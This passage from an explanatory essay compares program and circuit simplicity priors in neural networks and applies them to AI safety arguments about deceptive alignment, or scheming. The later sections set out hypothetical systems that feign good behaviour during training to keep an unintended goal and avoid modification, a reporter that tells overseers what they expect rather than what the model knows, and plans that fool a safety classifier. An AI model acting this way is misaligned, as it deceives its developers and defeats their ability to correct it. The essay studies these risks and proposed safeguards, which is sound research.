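The objection from fixed size is therefore partly right. For a network that runs once from input to output, these theorems support a preference for small circuits, but not for short programs with long running times. For models that loop, or that write tokens and read them back, the theory is more compatible with a preference for short programs. Musat expects the theorem to extend to most Turing-complete looped architectures, but a real model that runs its layers twice, or a few dozen times, still has a fixed limit on how many steps it can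 compute.

### Why random weights do not reproduce the universal prior

The link between small norms and short programs concerns the smallest network for each function, so it doesn't automatically apply to networks with random weights. Musat considers looped networks whose width grows without limit and whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. These networks behave in one of two ways, depending on the expected number of non-zero weights.

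If this number grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network below any fixed norm shrinks to zero. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output because, for example, a thousand non-zero weights scattered over billions of possible positions will hardly ever form a path from input to output.

Assigning probabilities directly by norm doesn't work either. About 2<sup>*K*</sup> functions have complexity near *K*, and each needs only about *K*/log<sub>2</sub> *K* non-zero weights. For the probabilities to have a finite sum, each non-zero weight would need a penalty of at least log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. This is about 10 bits when *K* is 1,000 and about 20 when *K* is a million, and it keeps growing with *K*, so no fixed penalty per weight is enough for all functions.

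Networks with an unlimited number of non-zero weights might still compute simple functions with substantial probability, because many different settings can compute the same function. Musat leaves open both this case and priors that also draw the network's size at random. The negative finding contrasts with the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues found in finite networks without loops.

### Building the preference into the objective

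Developers could also add a preference for short programs deliberately. One way is to extend the minimum description length method to models that don't fit the data exactly. The learner then minimises the length of the model's description plus the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the model's help:

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, h)$$

The prior α(*h*) determines how many bits it takes to encode each setting *h* of the weights. The second term is the usual training loss. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask whether some prior over a transformer's weights gives the same guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity, which is to compress any data as well as any computable method does, up to a constant.

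Because a transformer of fixed size can't run every program, it can't offer this guarantee. They prove that a family of growing transformers can. Their construction writes a program into special tokens placed before the input and compiles an interpreter that simulates a Turing machine into the remaining weights. The prior assigns a *k*-bit program a code length of *k* bits and gives zero probability to weights that don't have this form. To simulate a machine that runs for *t* steps with *s* cells of memory, the transformer needs a number of layers proportional to *t* and a context length proportional to *s*.

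This proves that a program prior over transformers exists, but the preference for short programs comes entirely from the choice of prior. A program of a million steps would need on the order of a million layers, so for existing models the construction covers only very short computations. Shaw and colleagues add that imitating a Turing machine wastes a transformer's ability to compute in parallel. They recommend more flexible priors, and prove that the guarantee also holds for an objective that ordinary gradient methods can optimise. This objective uses a mixture of bell curves as the prior for the weights and adjusts the mixture during training.

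### Universal induction as an ideal

One can also argue for program priors without making claims about how networks behave. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction is the right standard for any general-purpose learner, and that theorists should measure real systems by how far they fall short of it.

Their argument adds a step to the counting argument described earlier. Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and the learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits and predicts 0 for the input 0. The remainder of *x*<sup>3</sup> − 4*x*<sup>2</sup> − 6*x* + 9 after division by 19 fits just as well and predicts 9. Each rule belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so preferring small classes doesn't favor either one.

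Past success can't justify a preference either, because learning from experience which preferences work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. A learner therefore needs some preference before it sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program can produce them from the information the learner already has. They represent this information as a string *q*, which could be a snapshot of the web, and let every program look things up in it.

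Let *M<sup>q</sup>* be the universal prior for programs with access to *q*, and let μ be any competing predictor with code *p*. On any data *x*, they prove that

$$\text{error of } M^q - \text{error of } \mu \le I^q(p:x) + \text{constant}$$

where *I<sup>q</sup>*(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits of information about *x* that *p* contains beyond what is in *q*. A predictor can beat the ideal by a large margin only if its code already contains part of the answer, as it would if someone had copied the test set into it. A long string of random digits in the code doesn't help, because it has no information about the data. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

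Ebtekar and colleagues list McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg among the philosophers and theorists who reject Solomonoff induction as a gold standard. A central difficulty is that simplicity depends on the programming language. For any distribution over sequences of a given finite length, some choice of universal machine makes the "universal" prior match it, so on finite data "simple" could stand for any preference.

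The string *q* is meant to address this. If a learner has access to a more suitable language, *q* contains an interpreter for it, which a short program can find and use. This works well for an engineer with a computer and an internet connection, but less well for an untrained network, for which Ebtekar and colleagues suggest only that *q* might include common computing primitives. Whether parity counts as simple for a circuit depends on its gates, and the theory doesn't specify which gates belong to a given architecture.

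No real learner can achieve the guarantee, either. For every computable predictor, there is a competitor that takes about the same time to run, confidently predicts the opposite, and outperforms it by an unlimited margin on some sequence. The ideal also ignores running time, so it would predict pseudorandom strings that look like noise to any practical model. The theorem is a strong reason to use universal induction as a standard for a learner with unlimited computation, but it doesn't show how closely a fixed-size network approaches that standard.

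Ebtekar and colleagues cite work by Grau-Moya and others, who trained a network on the outputs of random programs run with a time limit. The results suggest that the network learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. The training data doesn't determine the network's outputs on unseen inputs, so the network must have had a useful bias of its own, but this doesn't show that the bias was towards short programs.

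### From preferred settings to trained ones

The volume results describe a random draw from all the settings that fit the data, and the norm results describe the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent instead starts from one random setting and moves in small steps that reduce the loss. It could miss a large region of good settings if its path leads elsewhere, and it could often end in a small region that is easy to reach.

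Small experiments suggest that drawing networks at random is sometimes a good guide to how trained networks perform on new data. Buzaglo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chiang and others, in which networks drawn at random until they fitted the training data did as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, independently of the others, fitting 50 examples would take about 10<sup>15</sup> draws. The number of draws grows so quickly with the number of examples that direct comparisons are impractical for anything like a language model.

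Mingard and colleagues instead changed the simplicity bias and then trained the networks normally. Earlier studies could not vary this bias much, so it was hard to tell whether the bias or some other property produced the good results. In networks with tanh activations, larger random weights weaken the bias, which makes such a test possible. On very complex target functions, the networks performed poorly whether the bias was strong or weak, as one would expect if success depends on a match between the bias and the data.

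For weight norms, the evidence is more indirect. Musat notes that some networks first memorise their training data and begin to generalise only after much more training, and that weight decay alone can cause this change. Noise and early stopping also tend to keep weights small. But the norm in Jacot's theorem isn't the one that ordinary weight decay reduces, and it isn't clear whether common training methods reduce it. Both theorems describe the best solutions that exist, whether or not training finds them. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that gradient descent may learn one sub-circuit at a time, with a pause before each, but a proof would have to show that it always gets past these pauses.

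There is also good reason to doubt that any practical training method always finds the shortest description. Jacot cites a 2023 paper for the claim that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit did much better than brute force. Cryptography suggests a similar limit. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit once its secret key is built in, so a learner that always found the smallest circuit could predict the function after a moderate number of examples. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient learner can do this. Training may still find short descriptions for the kinds of data people care about, but that would have to depend on the data as well as the network.

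Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds the solutions that score best on its objective. They hand-built a transformer that solved an algorithmic task, compressed well and generalised strongly to new inputs. This solution scored better on their objective than the alternatives. But networks trained on the same objective from random weights, using standard optimisers, didn't find such a solution.

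## What this changes in arguments about the goals a network learns

The choice between programs and circuits matters for one argument in AI safety in particular, that training might produce a system with goals its developers never intended. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives a detailed version in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* It concerns a system that behaves well in training only because good behaviour now will help it reach some other goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and other researchers call it scheming. In outline, the argument runs:

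1. Among algorithms that do equally well in training, training favours simple ones.
2. A general search procedure, which looks for actions that achieve a goal, is simple if the goal is short.
3. Many different goals would score well in training, because a system with almost any long-term goal could work out that good behaviour stops its developers from changing it.
4. Training may therefore select a system with an unintended goal.

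Hubinger divides a network into a world model, a search procedure and a goal. Every capable network needs the first two, so the comparison depends on the goal. A network that shares its developers' goal has to store a full description of it or a reliable way of pointing to it, and either gets longer as the goal gets more complicated. A deceptive network can store a goal as short as collecting gold coins, because it can work out what the developers want from its knowledge of the world when it needs to.

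Only Premise 2 depends on a prior over programs. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity in this debate often too vague, and takes Hubinger's notion to be the length of the algorithm's code. By that measure, a search procedure is equally simple however long it runs. Premise 1 requires only some preference for short descriptions, which could be descriptions of circuits. Premise 3 is a claim about behaviour and doesn't depend on a prior, although the weight given to all those goals does.

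### Counting functions and counting settings

Premise 3 often takes the form of a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are unintended goals.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions give the right answer to all 992. The share that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

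Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why ordinary training finds functions that generalize. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training found a network with similar parameters that scored 98.5%.

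Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if one divides a die's outcomes by the angle at which it comes to rest instead of by face, the principle predicts that dice often balance on a corner. Without this principle, Belrose and Pope see little reason to expect scheming, and they estimate the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

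In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger answered that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or parameter settings. Suppose a learner sees points on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many programs compute that one function, because any amount of unused text can be added to the shortest program. Continuing the line leaves more bits unused than memorising does, so counting programs or parameter settings favours it.

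This answers the parody, but it doesn't yet show that settings with unintended goals are more numerous under the corrected count. Suppose the developers' goal takes 1,000 bits to specify, and almost any other values of those bits would specify a long-term goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. If the networks are otherwise identical, the deceptive settings outnumber the honest ones by a factor of nearly 2<sup>1,000</sup>. But 1,000 bits is only about 63 parameters of 16 bits each, so if the extra reasoning that deception requires fixes more than 63 additional parameters, the honest settings are more numerous.

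Nobody can do this count for a real network. Hubinger conceded in the discussion that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do it, and a critic agreed. The talk doesn't settle whether honest networks are ten bits or 10,000 bits behind. The criticism therefore defeats counting arguments about functions, but nobody has reliable numbers for the repaired version.

Small experiments show that training can produce an unintended goal, and that the goal may be easy to correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right rather than to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless other rules would also have fitted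 the new data. People on Steven Byrnes's side of the debate would not expect such a simple network to scheme anyway, because it does not represent the fact that it is being trained.

### Search and rules of thumb as circuits

Premise 2 changes if the descriptions are circuits. Suppose a game allows ten moves from every position, and a rule of 1,000 gates computes the position that follows a move. To look three moves ahead, the player computes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 positions. A program for this takes about 22,000 bits, while the unrolled circuit has 1,110 copies of the rule, or 1.11 million gates, plus gates to score and compare the results.

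The player could instead rely on stored rules of thumb, each of which recognises a pattern of 20 bits and triggers a move. Such a rule takes about 21 gates in a circuit and about 200 bits in a program. The next table shows how many of these rules cost as much as the search:

| Moves ahead | Gates for the search | Equally large stock of rules, as a circuit | Equally long stock of rules, as a program |
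|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 480 | about 110 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 5,200 | about 110 |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 53,000 | about 110 |
| 6 | 1.1 billion | 53 million | about 110 |

If 10,000 rules of thumb score as well in training as a three-move search, a program prior strongly favours the search, while a circuit prior strongly favours the rules. The two priors agree only when a few rules are enough or when no number of rules that fits in the network is enough.

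A large stock of such rules has no single goal that could be swapped for another, so premise 3 applies less well. This fits Belrose and Pope's view that networks learn heuristics for particular contexts, and that a "goal" is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient, because the machinery must retain information that matters only for other goals. The table supports a similar argument in terms of gates. A network full of heuristics can still do harmful things in unfamiliar situations, but such harm would be less likely to serve one consistent plan.

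Belrose and Pope go further and argue that even a network that does search may not pursue the goal it searches with. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the winner to be a plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever. They expect this rather than a clever plot to prevent lawsuits because the classifier has learned only the simple features that distinguished safe from risky plans in its training data. The example is convincing for a crude classifier, but a system that could accurately predict the consequences of its plans would give more reason to worry.

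### How much search still fits

The circuit count overstates how much a transformer must store to run a search, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. If it handles each game position at a separate token, a three-move search needs three stored copies of the rule, one for each successive move, instead of 1,110. A window of 8,192 tokens has room for the 1,110 positions in this search, but not for the 11,110 in a four-move search.

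Depth is less of an obstacle here. If each move takes four layers, and comparing the results takes one more layer per move, a 32-layer network can look six moves ahead. It would have to ignore most of the moves to fit the search into its window. If it considers only the two most promising moves at each position, looking six moves ahead involves 126 positions.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal values of networks, has found signs of such look-ahead within a single pass. A chess network's internal values contained information about later moves in its preferred line of play. In a language model writing rhyming verse, candidate rhyme words were active before the model began the line that would end with one of them. Both findings are evidence against the idea that a single pass contains only reflexes, but they don't show that either network has a general search procedure that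 would work equally well with a different goal.

Scheming may not need much look-ahead. Belrose and Pope suggest that it requires chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement if deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. But the reasoning in Hubinger's talk is short: a system whose goal is gold coins will get more of them if it survives training, so it should do what the developers want for now. A network with dozens of layers could perform a few extra steps of this kind, although finding out what the developers want might take many more.

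With a chain of thought, a model can spread its search over many passes, as the small Sudoku transformers did, so a long search needs no more weights than a short one. Premise 2 then regains much of its force. The preference for rules of thumb still applies to what the model computes within each pass.

Some tasks also can't be solved by any set of rules small enough to fit in the network. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the argument is about powerful future systems, which by assumption can already plan and deceive. If training has to produce those abilities anyway, it doesn't matter how unlikely a prior makes them. The circuit view then matters for comparing goals only if one goal takes more computation to pursue than another.

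Replacing programs with circuits does not affect Hubinger's second argument, which uses no simplicity prior. It assumes that the result of training depends on the path training takes. Early in training, a network learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal. Correcting them takes many small changes, each with a smaller benefit than the last. If the network already understands the training process, turning a stand-in into a long-term goal might improve its score at once, because the network would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. The argument's weak point is its assumption that such a change is small and easy for gradient descent to find. The talk gives no direct evidence for this.

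### Charging for computation as a safeguard

Because deception takes extra reasoning, a training method that penalises computation might prevent it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three kinds of system that search for good actions:

- An honest system stores an approximation of the developers' goal and pursues it.
- A simple deceptive system stores only a short goal of its own, and works out the developers' goal again each time.
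- A fast deceptive system stores both goals, along with a test for whether training is over.

The fast deceptive system is slightly slower and slightly more complex than the honest one, so penalties on running time and description length both favour the honest system. The simple deceptive system has a shorter description than the honest system but takes longer to run. A prior favours the honest system over the simple deceptive one if its penalty per step, in bits, is large enough for the extra running time to outweigh the shorter description.

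The measures of complexity described earlier differ enormously in this respect. Suppose that storing the developers' goal takes 1,000 bits and working it out takes 10,000 extra steps, on top of a million steps that both systems need. The last two rows of the table also include a rough cost for reading the stored goal:

| Measure | Cost of storing the goal, in bits | Cost of working it out, in bits | Favours |
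|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 1,000 | 0 | deceptive system |
| Levin's Kt | 1,000 | 0.01 | deceptive system |
| KT | 2,000 | 10,000 | honest system |
| Circuit description | 20,000 | 420,000 | honest system |

A speed prior with a logarithmic penalty for time, like Levin's, would therefore hardly help here. Even a heavy penalty would come mostly from the million steps of ordinary planning that both systems need. If the deceptive system could work out the goal in 100 steps, the honest system would score worse on every measure in the table.

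Hubinger notes that an ordinary network has a hard limit on computation time, not a penalty that grows with use. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes starting with very little computation per action and increasing it only until the system performs well. If an honest system needs 30 layers and a deceptive one needs 34, training would stop at a depth that only the honest one can use. With 40 layers, both would fit, and the deceptive system's shorter description would count in its favour. The method therefore requires developers to stop within a narrow range that they can't measure directly.

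The argument is also weaker for systems with memory. A system that can carry information from one task to the next has to work out the developers' goal only once, so the computation this adds per task becomes negligible. The post recommends avoiding this kind of memory, but that would rule out many useful agents.

The main objection in Hubinger's talk is that strong speed penalties make networks perform worse. It relies on double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls as networks get larger, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes at about the size where a network can just fit its training data, so the smallest network that fits tends to generalise worst. One reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay adds that larger networks have more slow algorithms to choose from, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more.

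But the experiment in the talk varied the size of the network's internal representation, which is closer to width than depth. Scaling studies have also found that networks with quite different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers may be able to limit depth with little loss of performance. Double descent is therefore stronger evidence against minimising circuit size than against minimising depth.

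Heavy penalties can also favour memorised answers and shortcuts that fail outside the training data. For example, a network might learn to simulate bouncing balls from examples where each ball hits only its near neighbours. It can save computation by never checking distant pairs, but its predictions will go wrong once the balls mix. Hubinger reports that almost every prior designed to prevent deception ends up favouring something like a lookup table.

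Researchers have proposed a circuit-size penalty for a related problem, which is to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what another network, the predictor, knows. An honest reporter translates the predictor's internal values into answers. A bad one works out what a human would believe and reports that. The bad reporter has to redo the human's reasoning, while the honest one can look up results that the predictor has already computed, so a charge on gates may favour honesty. An improved version also rewards reporters that work only with a predictor as complex as the real one. The honest reporter then wins if

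$$\text{its gates} < \text{gates of the bad reporter} + \text{gates of the predictor outside its model of humans}$$

If the honest reporter needs 12 million gates and the bad one needs 10 million, the circuit prior favors the honest reporter when the last term is 5 million and the bad one when it is 1 million. The guarantee therefore fails when translation is hard compared with the predictor's own computation. A bad reporter might also be able to check, using few gates, that it is working with the real predictor, which would reduce the honest reporter's advantage. Hubinger once hoped that a circuit prior might also prevent deceptive alignment, but no longer thinks it would.

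*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a sharp speed penalty would eliminate the extra reasoning deception needs. It also presents the rebuttal that, with enough variety in the tasks, both speed and simplicity may favour a network that itself searches for algorithms. Such a network would probably search fastest by trying simple algorithms first, so the speed penalty on the outer network need not apply to the algorithms it finds. Whether a minimal circuit could itself contain a scheming subprocess is a separate, disputed question.

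None of these penalties would stop a network from openly pursuing the wrong goal. In the coin game, running to the right takes less computation than finding the coin and is also simpler to describe. The developers fixed that mistake by changing the training levels, and a penalty on computation would have made it more likely.
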